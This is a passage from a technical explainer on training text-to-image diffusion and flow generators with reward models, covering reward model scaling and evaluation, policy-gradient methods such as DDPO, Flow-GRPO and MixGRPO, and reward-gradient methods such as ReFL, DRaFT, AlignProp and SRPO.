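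Seedream 3.0 gained 10.7 points with the largest reward model and less than one point with the smallest. FLUX.1-dev got most of its improvement from the 1- and 2-billion-parameter reward models and improved little with larger ones. A smaller version of Seedream also gained less than the full one when the reward model grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters (1.8 points against 3.2), so a larger reward model may be worth using only for a generator good enough to benefit from the extra feedback.

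Wu, Gao and colleagues argue that reward models scale well because the "yes" probability suits the way vision-language models work. Their comparison only modestly supports this. Seedream 3.0 reached 80.7 when an 8-billion-parameter reward model used an ordinary head, 81.0 when it used the "yes" probability on single images, and 81.6 when it also had a reference picture. The ordinary head alone therefore achieved 6.6 of the 7.5 points gained.

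Training the reward model to explain its answers helped more, raising the score from 81.6 to 83.6. A stronger vision-language model wrote the explanations for training. The version used for tuning gives its answer before the explanation, so the developers can take the probability of "yes" without waiting for the explanation.

### How much more data helps

Ban and colleagues tested how the number of human votes affects the tuned generator. They saved copies of the Arena reward model at several points during its single pass through the votes and used each copy to tune FLUX.2-dev. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each tuned generator's pictures with the untuned generator's on 1,000 prompts. A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement.

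| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate over the untuned generator |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 0.537 |
| About 100,000 | 0.607 |
| About 500,000 | 0.611 |
| Full set, over 5 million | 0.642 |

The win rate rises with each increase in the number of votes, but by uneven amounts, and each figure is the best of five checkpoints from one run. The 95% interval for the full set is 0.617 to 0.666. If the other intervals are about as wide, the gain from 100,000 to 500,000 votes is indistinguishable from zero, and the last gain is at most weak evidence of an improvement. Every run also used the same separate rewards for following the prompt, so the preference votes account for only part of the improvement over the untuned generator.

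Another reason the first step is hard to interpret is that the copy of the reward model saved after 10,000 votes had hardly any training as well as little data. The model trained on about a thousand pairs at a time, so that copy had gone through only about ten updates. A developer with only 10,000 votes could train on them several times and might do better than 0.537.

The ranking of the two reward models also depends on the judge. When Ban and colleagues replaced their own Arena reward model with PickScore in the same recipe, the win rate fell from 0.642 to 0.581 with Gemini as judge, but rose from 0.561 to 0.611 with GPT-5.4. PickScore is a much smaller network trained on about a tenth as many votes. More votes seem to help, but these results can't show how much people would notice the difference.

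### Training on absolute ratings

All the reward models above learned from comparisons. If raters have given each image a pointwise score $y$ instead, the reward model can learn to predict it directly, with a squared-error loss:

$$L_{\text{point}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{c,x,y}\big(r_\phi(c,x)-y\big)^2$$

The team behind Qwen-Image-2.0-RL asked raters for scores from 1 to 5 and had a vision-language model give a probability to each of the five answers. The reward is the average of the five scores, weighted by those probabilities:

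$$r_\phi(c,x) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\; p_\phi(s\mid x,c)$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 5% to a score of 2, 15% to 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5, the reward is their weighted average, 4.05. Averaging turns five grades into a continuous scale, so two pictures whose most likely score is 4 can still receive different rewards.

Absolute ratings require raters to use the scale in the same way. A strict rater and a lenient one may agree on which of two lighthouse pictures is better but give that picture a 3 and a 5, and the squared-error loss then trains the reward model to fit both scores as if the difference came from the picture rather than the raters.

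Xu, Gao and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both from the same type of vision-language model, and used each to tune the generator. They report that the ratings led to consistently better images, with finer texture and fewer artefacts, and they adopted pointwise training for all their vision-language reward models. They attribute this to ratings recording how good an image is, rather than only which of two is better.

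This is useful experience from a team building a large generator, but it isn't strong evidence. The published comparison shows pictures for only three prompts and doesn't report how often people preferred one model's pictures to the other's. The two datasets also differed in more than the form of the label. For the ratings, the team took prompts from high-quality portrait photographs and rewrote them, and raters scored quality and fidelity. For the comparisons, raters followed a strict order of priorities: match to the prompt, then distortions, then texture, then aesthetic appeal.

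Xu, Gao and colleagues say the comparison isolates the training method, because both datasets drew on the same pool of generators and focused on aesthetic quality and texture. They also note that most pairs from good generators show no serious mismatch or distortion, so raters choose between them on texture and appeal. But a reward model trained on ratings of portrait-based prompts could lead to better skin and fabric because of those prompts. To separate the two explanations, raters would have to both rate and compare the same images under the same instructions.

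Even if the finding holds, the fixed scale may not explain it. The team's tuning method subtracts the average reward of the images made for a prompt, so adding a point to every image's reward would change nothing. Ratings could still help by giving better estimates of how much better one image is than another.

### What held-out accuracy can show

Developers usually choose between reward models by held-out accuracy, which they can measure without a generator. This accuracy counts only whether the preferred picture got the higher score, not by how much. A reward model that scores every preferred picture 0.01 higher has perfect accuracy, and so does one that gives glossy pictures a huge bonus, as long as those pictures are the preferred ones in the test set. Fine-tuning a generator on these two models could produce very different pictures.

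In the RewardDance results, a reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs from its own dataset can be misleading. The 4-billion-parameter reward model was four points less accurate on these pairs than the 2-billion one, yet the version of Seedream trained with it scored 4.2 points higher. Accuracy on pairs from other public datasets was a better guide, and Wu, Gao and colleagues recommend relying on it. It was still imperfect, since the 8-billion model led to a better generator than the 4-billion one even though the two were equally accurate on those pairs.

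A reward model can also get better at predicting human choices while getting worse at something important, such as recognising the correct caption for an image. Su and colleagues gave reward models an image with two captions and checked whether the correct one scored higher. On Winoground, where the captions describe the same things in different arrangements, HPSv3 was right 66.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL, with no preference training, was right 83.4% of the time. On ImageRewardDB, however, it predicted human choices correctly 56.6% of the time, compared with 66.8% for HPSv3.

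Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's base model, but Ma and colleagues say they started from the older Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap between HPSv3 and Qwen2.5-VL may come from the difference between the two Qwen models. The main finding doesn't depend on this comparison, because when Su and colleagues trained a newer Qwen model on ImageRewardDB themselves, it also lost visual understanding. Updating fewer weights prevented little of the loss.

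The cause they propose lies in the pairs. A score can be split into a part that depends only on the image and a part that depends on how well the image fits the prompt:

$$r_\phi(c,x) = a_\phi(x) + m_\phi(c,x)$$

The two images in an ordinary preference pair differ both in $a_\phi(x)$, the part of the reward that depends only on the image, and in how well they match the caption. The network can therefore often predict the winner from $a_\phi$ alone, for example by preferring sharp pictures. If the pair is instead one image with a right and a wrong caption, $a_\phi(x)$ is the same on both sides and cancels out of the loss, so the network learns only how well the image matches the caption.

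Su and colleagues added 37,444 such pairs to about 120,000 ordinary ones. The resulting reward model scored 66.3% on ImageRewardDB, half a point below HPSv3. They then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA with it and, for comparison, with several other reward models. On GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, the generators tuned with the new model beat those tuned with the others by an average of 5.5%. This shows that two reward models with nearly the same held-out accuracy can train generators with different abilities. It does not show that people would prefer the pictures overall, because the added pairs teach the same skills that GenEval tests.

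*DiT-Reward* (2026) found something similar without changing the preference data. Its reward model, built from an image generator's network, scores 77.6% on HPDv3, close to the 76.9% of HPSv3, which uses a vision-language model. When each was used to tune a generator under matched settings, the two changed the generator in different ways. The paper suggests that DiT-Reward is better at judging structure and HPSv3 at judging whether a picture follows the text.

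Comparing reward models by accuracy is more informative when they differ in little else. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge edits to existing pictures. The models had the same architecture and the same 200,000 training samples, and differed only in the text that some of them also learned to write. One learned from preferences alone, one also learned to write short descriptions, one learned to write critiques of the edits, and one learned from critiques that the researchers had matched to the wrong samples by shuffling them.

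| Text used in training | Held-out accuracy | Gain in the tuned editor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled critiques | 68.3% | 0.49 |
| None | 79.2% | 0.82 |
| Descriptions | 82.3% | 0.89 |
| Matching critiques | 85.1% | 1.00 |

The order is the same in both columns and on a second editing benchmark. Four reward models are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that accuracy is a reasonable way to choose between versions of one reward model. It is much less reliable for choosing between reward models built on different networks or trained on different data, though published accuracy tables encourage this use.

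## Reinforcement learning on sampled images

A reward model can score any picture, and the aim is to train the generator to make high-scoring pictures more probable. The probability of a finished picture takes far too long to compute, so reinforcement learning adjusts the separate denoising steps, whose probabilities are quick to compute.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of states, actions and rewards. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward comes when the game ends. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) described denoising in the same terms. The state is the noisy image $x_t$, the prompt and the timestep. The action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ that the sampler moves to. The reward is zero at every step except the last,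 where it is the finished image's score, $r(c,x_0)$. They called the method denoising diffusion policy optimisation, or DDPO.

In the original diffusion sampler, each action is partly random. The network determines an average next image, $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds fresh noise with a preset standard deviation $\sigma_t$:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

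This is an ordinary normal density, so one run of the network is enough to calculate it. The gradient of the average reward then needs only these step probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x_0)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(c,x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

To estimate the right-hand side, the developers generate a batch of pictures and keep all the intermediate images. For each step, they compute the change in the weights that would make that step more probable and multiply it by the score of the finished picture. They then average over the sampled paths instead of solving the integral over all noisy paths. The reward can be any number, including the output of a non-differentiable program, because this method doesn't need the reward's gradient.

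At each step, fresh noise moves the image slightly away from $\mu_\theta$. If the final image scores highly, the update shifts $\mu_\theta$ towards the noisy image sampled at that step, even though much of the noise had no effect on the score. The sampler draws thousands of random numbers at every step but receives only one reward at the end, so the method needs many images to distinguish the noise that affected the score from the noise that didn't.

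Black and colleagues first tried DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with rewards for qualities that are hard to specify in a prompt, such as a small JPEG file size. The generator tuned for small files removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. Black and colleagues also rewarded pictures for matching prompts in which one of 45 animals was riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how closely its description matched the prompt.

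The original generator never succeeded with some of these prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed, since no picture would have earned a good reward. The generator improved on it by learning from other prompts at the same time. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, though nobody had requested that style. The researchers suspect that most training images of such scenes were drawings, or that simple drawings were easier for the vision-language model to recognise.

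### A penalty on every step

The first DDPO experiments had no penalty for drifting away from the original generator. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, used nearly the same policy gradient and added one. The KL penalty in the shared objective compares the probabilities of finished pictures, which brings back the integral. They replaced it with a sum over steps that can never be smaller:

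$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

Each term on the right compares two normal distributions with the same spread, so it reduces to a squared distance:

$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

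The substitute is stricter than the original penalty. If the tuned generator made exactly the same pictures as before but reached them by different noisy paths, the original penalty would be zero but the substitute would not. Fan and colleagues also left one term out of the gradient of this penalty to save computation, so DPOK follows the shared objective only approximately.

The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward model, at first on one prompt at a time. For comparison, they trained other copies on 20,000 pictures from the original generator, weighted by reward. Eight raters compared the results for four prompts and preferred the reinforcement learning version for both prompt matching and image quality. When the researchers removed the penalty, some pictures had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes.

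Human judgements can correct an association from pretraining. In one example, the original generator often drew whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. After training, it drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from -0.52 to 1.12.

Training on many prompts took longer and needed more tuning. On 183 varied prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and a separate aesthetic score stayed about the same. The rise in ImageReward shows that the optimiser works, but it is weak evidence that people would prefer the pictures, because the model was trained to increase that score.

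### Adding noise to a flow model

DDPO and DPOK rely on the randomness of the diffusion sampler, but flow models usually have a deterministic one. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this is a problem. A step with only one possible outcome has no convenient probability for training to raise or lower. The sampler also explores very little, because only the starting noise varies.

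Noise added to an ordinary flow sampler would spoil the pictures, because the network would meet images noisier than it expects at that timestep. The sampler therefore has to compensate. The equation with the right compensation is

$$dx_t=\Big[v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

Here $t$ runs backwards from 1 to 0, $dw$ is a small amount of random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its scale. The gradient $\nabla\log p_t$ points towards more probable noisy images. The noise spreads the images out, and the extra term cancels this spread. The distribution of images at each timestep therefore stays the same, although the individual paths are now random.

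A flow model doesn't output $\nabla\log p_t$, but its velocity contains the same information. For the straight line between image and noise,

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)=-\frac{x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{t}$$

The sum $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the image, which one can check by putting in $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ and $v=\epsilon-x_0$. Calling this estimate $\hat\epsilon$, a sampling step of size $h$ becomes

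$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\,v_\theta-\frac{h\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z$$

where $z$ is fresh normal noise. The sampler takes its usual step, removes some extra old noise, and puts new noise in its place.

Suppose the image is halfway to noise ($t=0.5$), the step is 0.1 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.7. An ordinary step would reduce the noise level from 0.5 to 0.4. The extra noise removal lowers it to 0.351, and the fresh noise raises it to about 0.415. The excess over 0.4 comes from the step size and shrinks with smaller steps.

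Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, so that the random noise added during sampling is largest when the image is noisiest. With $a=0.1$, training was slow because the images varied too little. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up training, but raising it further to 1.0 brought no additional benefit. Larger values damaged the images so badly that they received no reward and training failed.

### Comparing pictures in a group

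Random steps make a policy gradient possible, but a raw reward is a poor guide to how strongly to reinforce a picture. A score of 0.6 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and disappointing for an easy one. Some reinforcement learning methods train another network to predict the expected reward, and Fan and colleagues did this in their runs with many prompts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from work on language models, removes the need for that network. It generates a group of $G$ pictures for the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the others:

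$$A^i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, $A^i$, is the picture's advantage. If four pictures have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so their advantages are about -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps that produced the last two pictures more likely and the steps that produced the first two less likely.

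Rewards of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates at a similar strength across prompts, but it also turns tiny differences in reward into large differences in advantage. If the four pictures are about equally good, errors in the reward model may decide their order, and the generator will learn from that order. The best of four bad pictures can also get an advantage of 1.34. If all four rewards are equal, the generator learns nothing from the group.

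Generating pictures is slow, so developers want more than one update from each batch. After the first update, the pictures come from a slightly outdated policy, $p_{\text{old}}$. Flow-GRPO corrects for this with a ratio at every step:

$$\rho_t^i(\theta)=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-h}^i\mid x_t^i,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-h}^i\mid x_t^i,c)}$$

A ratio of 1.1 means that the current policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take that step. (With continuous images these are densities, but the ratio works in the same way.) The full objective to maximise is

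$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^iA^i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\delta,1+\delta)\,A^i\big)-\beta D_t^i\Big)\Big]$$

The inner sum covers the $T$ sampling steps. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\delta$ to $1+\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.2 and the advantage is 1.34, the objective increases as the step becomes more probable, until the ratio reaches 1.2, and then stays flat. For an advantage of -1.34, the objective increases as the ratio falls to 0.8 and then stays flat. Clipping prevents one batch from changing the policy too far, since the old pictures become less representative of what the policy generates as it changes. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum leaves the full correction in place.

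The last term, $D_t^i$, is the step's KL penalty. For a flow model it works out as a weighted squared difference between two velocities:

$$D_t=\frac{h}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big)^2\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

During training, Liu and colleagues generated pictures in groups of 24, using 10 sampling steps for each picture instead of the 40 they used for testing. The 10-step pictures had blurred details and shifted colours, but their rewards still distinguished better pictures from worse ones in the same group. Using fewer steps made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. With 5 steps, training was sometimes slower than with 10.

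*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the advantage is the same at every step, although the ratio changes. If a picture gets a good score for its composition, Flow-GRPO therefore reinforces the late steps that drew its textures as much as the early ones that arranged it. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys a field that had grown to more than 200 papers, many about this problem. DenseGRPO, for instance, estimates the clean image after every step and credits each step with the resulting change in score. TreeGRPO continues several pictures from the same half-finished image, so differences between their scores must come from the later steps.

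### Where the computing time goes

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for training and makes it easier to tell which sampling steps affected the reward. Its sampler adds noise within a window of four steps and runs deterministically everywhere else, and training updates the policy only on those four steps. The images in a group start from the same noise, so any difference in their rewards must come from the window. The window begins at the noisiest steps, which settle the composition, and moves every 25 training iterations towards the steps that settle finer detail.

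They compared this with DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO that adds noise at every step, using the generator FLUX.1-dev.

| Method | Sampling steps per picture | Steps used for training | Time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 14 | 291 seconds |
| MixGRPO | 25 | 4 | about 150 seconds |
| MixGRPO-Flash, fastest version | 8 | 4 | 83 seconds |

MixGRPO trains on 71% fewer steps than DanceGRPO but cuts the time per iteration by only about half, because the reward model can score only a finished picture and the sampler still has to complete all 25 steps. These timings imply that each sampling step adds about 4 seconds to an iteration and each trained step about 14, so MixGRPO spends roughly 100 of its 150 seconds on sampling. Training on even fewer steps would save little, which is why the Flash version uses a faster solver for the deterministic part of sampling.

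The pictures from MixGRPO also scored higher. When HPSv2.1 was the only reward, the average ImageReward score rose from 1.09 before tuning to 1.14 with DanceGRPO and 1.40 with MixGRPO. ImageReward was not used in that training, so the gain is more than a better fit to HPSv2.1. However, the score from another reward model, UnifiedReward, did not rise, and a measure of how well the pictures matched their prompts fell slightly.

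It is less clear which steps to train on. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue for skipping the earliest steps, when the image has no stable structure and the reward is furthest away. They also skip the last steps, where the score hardly changes and training mostly overfits details. Li and colleagues, however, found that keeping the training window on the earliest steps gave an ImageReward score of 1.58, close to the 1.63 of the moving window.

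The two findings may be compatible. When Li and colleagues trained DanceGRPO on only the first four steps, it scored 1.24, worse than the 1.34 it scored with four random steps. DanceGRPO also adds noise at all the later steps, which makes it hard to tell what the early ones contributed. Early steps may be worth training only if the rest of the path is deterministic. DiffusionNFT, a method that learns by adding noise to finished pictures, avoids the choice of which steps to train because it needs no step probabilities.

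### What the training adds

Flow-GRPO is best known for raising Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The reward was an automatic check by GenEval's object detector and involved no human judgement, so the result is evidence about the algorithm, not about human taste.

The gains carried over to new prompts. Liu and colleagues trained one version on 60 types of object, and its accuracy on 20 other types rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Another version, trained to draw two to four objects, drew the correct number 48% of the time when asked for five or six, up from 13%.

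A higher score can still mean two things. The generator may have learned to draw something it never drew before, or it may now draw on the first attempt what it used to draw on the fifth. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, separated the two by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ pictures is correct. If $m$ of $n$ sampled pictures are correct, the estimate is

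$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a generator is asked for three giraffes, and 8 of its 32 pictures show exactly three. Then pass@1, the chance that a single picture is correct, is 25%, and pass@4, the chance that at least one of four is correct, is 70%. A user who makes four pictures and keeps the best one will usually get three giraffes, even though most of the pictures are wrong.

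Zhang and Liu made 32 pictures for each of GenEval's 553 prompts with the public Flow-GRPO model and with the untuned generator. None of the prompts had appeared in training. They accepted a picture only if it had exactly the requested number of objects, whereas GenEval's usual rule often allows extra ones. Their overall scores are therefore lower than under the usual rule, at 0.51 before tuning and 0.91 after.

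| Skill | Untuned, pass@1 | Untuned, pass@32 | Tuned, pass@1 | Tuned, pass@32 | Untuned pictures needed to match one tuned picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Colours on two objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | More than 128 |

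On the first four skills, one attempt by the tuned generator succeeds as often as 4 to 10 attempts by the untuned one, while pass@32 hardly changes. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening. But the untuned generator could already solve 347 of these 353 prompts within 32 attempts, so pass@32 had almost no room to rise even if tuning had taught the generator something new.

Spatial relations improved in a different way. The untuned generator failed all 32 attempts at 31 of the 100 relation prompts, while the tuned one solved those prompts 93% of the time. With 128 attempts per prompt, the untuned generator solved 89% of the relation prompts, fewer than the tuned one solved at the first attempt. Given "a dog right of a tie", the untuned generator usually drew a dog wearing a tie. Zhang and Liu call this kind of gain "unlocking". Prompts that gave colours for two objects showed some of both kinds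 of gain.

A developer can get much of the sharpening without any training. Picking the best of eight untuned pictures with the same object check recovered 90% of the gain on five of the six skills, but only 41% on the sixth, spatial relations. For those five skills, training is mainly a way to avoid making eight pictures for every one the user keeps. Averaging over the whole benchmark hides this difference, giving a figure of 31 untuned pictures for each tuned one, which fits none of the six skills.

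#### Why relations are different

Zhang and Liu begin their explanation by noting that GRPO compares pictures the generator has already made, so it can reinforce a correct arrangement only if at least one picture in the group has it. If the generator succeeds 2% of the time, 62% of groups of 24 will contain no success. The generator also can't search more widely when every picture fails, because the amount of noise at each step is a fixed setting. For a single prompt, training can therefore do little more than make existing successes more common.

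Prompts also share the same network, and the researchers think new abilities come from this sharing. The untuned generator largely ignored words such as "left of", but it succeeded on some relation prompts, and reinforcing those successes seems to have corrected the fault for the others. Relation prompts made up 41% of the training samples, so training made this correction often. Images of a dolphin on a bike in the DDPO experiments may have improved in the same way.

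A failure that concerns only one word gets no such help. The untuned generator drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear and rejected. The tuned generator did the same in all 32 attempts. When a version was trained without the KL penalty, all 32 of its pictures passed, but its pictures in general had lost much of their variety. This is consistent with the penalty having preserved the generator's original interpretation of the word. The reward measures whether the detector finds a bear, and many people would accept a toy bear that the detector rejects.

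The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and Liu tested only its predictions. They did not measure whether updates from one relation prompt help another. Relations also had the most room to improve and the largest share of the training data, so the public models can't show which of these mattered most.

In their own training runs, they used only relation prompts, with 60 of the 80 object types. After 26,000 pictures, the tuned generator was only about as good as picking the best of two or three untuned pictures, and it rarely solved the prompts that had seemed impossible. After 78,000, it solved those prompts 45% of the time if both objects had occurred in training, but only 14% if neither had. Another 17,000 pictures made no clear difference. Each result comes from a single run on one GPU, but an early rise in reward seems to be poor evidence that a generator has learned a new skill.

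## Gradients through the reward model and reward-weighted denoising

A policy gradient uses the reward model only as a source of scores. But the reward model is a neural network, so developers can also calculate how its score would change if any pixel were slightly different. ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp and SRPO pass this gradient back into the generator's weights. DiffusionNFT needs only the scores. It adds fresh noise to finished pictures and trains on them with a denoising loss, which avoids the sampling path.

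### ReFL: scoring a predicted picture

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the generator's weights determine the finished picture. The reward is then a function of the weights, and backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, can differentiate it. This is difficult because a sampler runs the network perhaps 50 times, and backpropagation has to go through all those runs in reverse.

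ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, avoids most of this chain. The sampler runs as usual, storing nothing for the gradient, until it reaches a randomly chosen late step. The network then predicts the clean image in one jump:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

ImageReward scores the prediction, and the gradient goes back through the reward model, the image decoder and a single run of the generator.

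The jump has to come late because early predictions are too poor to judge. In 40-step sampling runs, the predicted pictures all scored low for the first 15 steps, and their scores separated good pictures from bad ones only after about step 30. Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore picked a random step from the last ten. To slow overfitting, they also kept training on captioned images with the ordinary noise loss. On real users' prompts, annotators preferred the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the original 58.8% of the time.

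### DRaFT and AlignProp: differentiating the sampler

Later in 2023, two teams scored the finished picture and differentiated through the steps that produced it. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp.

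Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer at every sampling step. Ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one picture at a time takes about 20 GB of GPU memory, and Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the full sampling chain would take about 1,000 GB. They reduced this to 15 GB in two ways:

- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This left about 800,000 numbers to train instead of 800 million, and halved the memory.
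- Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest during the backward pass. This saved most of the remaining memory but roughly doubled the processing for each update.

Long chains caused problems even when they fitted in memory. With gradients through all 50 steps, AlignProp's generator produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts. To prevent this, the team differentiated through a random number of steps, from 0 to 50, at each update. Clark and colleagues found that gradients became extremely large as they passed through more steps, and that short chains gave better scores.

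| Method, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Steps differentiated | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 0.270 |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT | 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT | 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT | 1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1 | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 1 | 0.343 |

DRaFT-LV gets more training signal from each finished picture by making two slightly noisy copies of it, repeating the last denoising step on each, and adding up the gradients. It learned about twice as fast as one-step DRaFT, with about 10% more computation.

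Training only the last step changes the whole image, because the sampler uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues used the tuned weights for only the last few steps, the images changed little.

The two teams disagree about how many steps to use. In AlignProp's tests, one step gave a lower reward than ten, and a random number gave the highest. Part of the difference may come from gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. Clark and colleagues found that very tight clipping substantially improved training through all 50 steps. Both teams ranked the options by the score they were training on, so neither result shows which number of steps produces the pictures people like best.

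Prabhudesai and colleagues asked people to compare AlignProp with other methods. Raters preferred AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's 82% of the time and its match to the prompt 64% of the time.

### Why reward gradients find a scorer's faults quickly

Reward gradients raise the reward score much faster than early reinforcement learning did. On the same four GPUs, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach the same HPSv2 score that DDPO reached in about 23 hours. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, though on only 45 prompts, each naming an animal.

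A formula in *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the difference. Suppose one sampling step adds random noise $z$, scaled by $s$, to an average next image $\mu$, and let $R$ be the reward of the picture that results. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\mu+sz)\,z\big]=s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla R(\mu+sz)\big]$$

GRPO estimates the left side by multiplying each picture's reward by the noise that led to it. The right side is the average gradient of the reward. GRPO therefore estimates the reward gradient by trial and error, using one number per picture, while backpropagation calculates thousands of its components at once.

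The gradient is exact for the reward model's score, so training on it also exploits the score's errors. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this by prompting a generator for bears, dogs and mice and rewarding it when an image classifier labelled the pictures as cats. The tuned generator gave the animals cat-like textures but left their shapes mostly unchanged. A reward model that relies too much on texture or colour has the same weakness, and following its gradient trains the generator to exploit it.

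In the animal experiments, DRaFT's pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, that ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores while variety and the match to the prompt fell sharply. DDPO never reached a comparable score, so the results don't show whether it would have kept more variety and a closer match to the prompt at the same score.

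Kang and colleagues' method differentiates through one sampling step and adds a KL penalty at that step. After training, Clark and colleagues multiplied the added LoRA matrices by a number below 1, which moved the generator part of the way back to its original state. They had more success with this simpler remedy than with a KL penalty or stopping early.

### SRPO: known noise and paired prompts

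ReFL and the short versions of DRaFT train on late denoising steps, which mostly determine texture and colour. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, argue that training on these steps makes it easier for the generator to exploit a reward model's bias toward certain colours or smooth surfaces. Their method, SRPO (semantic relative preference optimisation), can also train on early steps.

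SRPO starts from a finished picture $x_0$ and adds noise $\epsilon$ that the program has recorded. To get back to a clean image, the network's estimate $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ removes only a small amount $\kappa$ of the noise, and the recorded noise removes the rest. For a flow model, the recovered image is

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\kappa\,\hat\epsilon_\theta-(t-\kappa)\,\epsilon}{1-t}=x_0+\frac{\kappa}{1-t}\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\theta)$$

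Suppose the image is 95% noise, so $t=0.95$. If the network removed all the noise in one step, the formula would multiply its error by 19. With $\kappa=0.025$, it multiplies the error by only 0.5. The reward model therefore gets a recognisable picture to score, and the gradient still reaches the network through $\hat\epsilon_\theta$.

SRPO also changes the reward. It scores the same image with two versions of the prompt, one with added words for a wanted quality, such as realism, and one with words for an unwanted quality. The reward is the difference:

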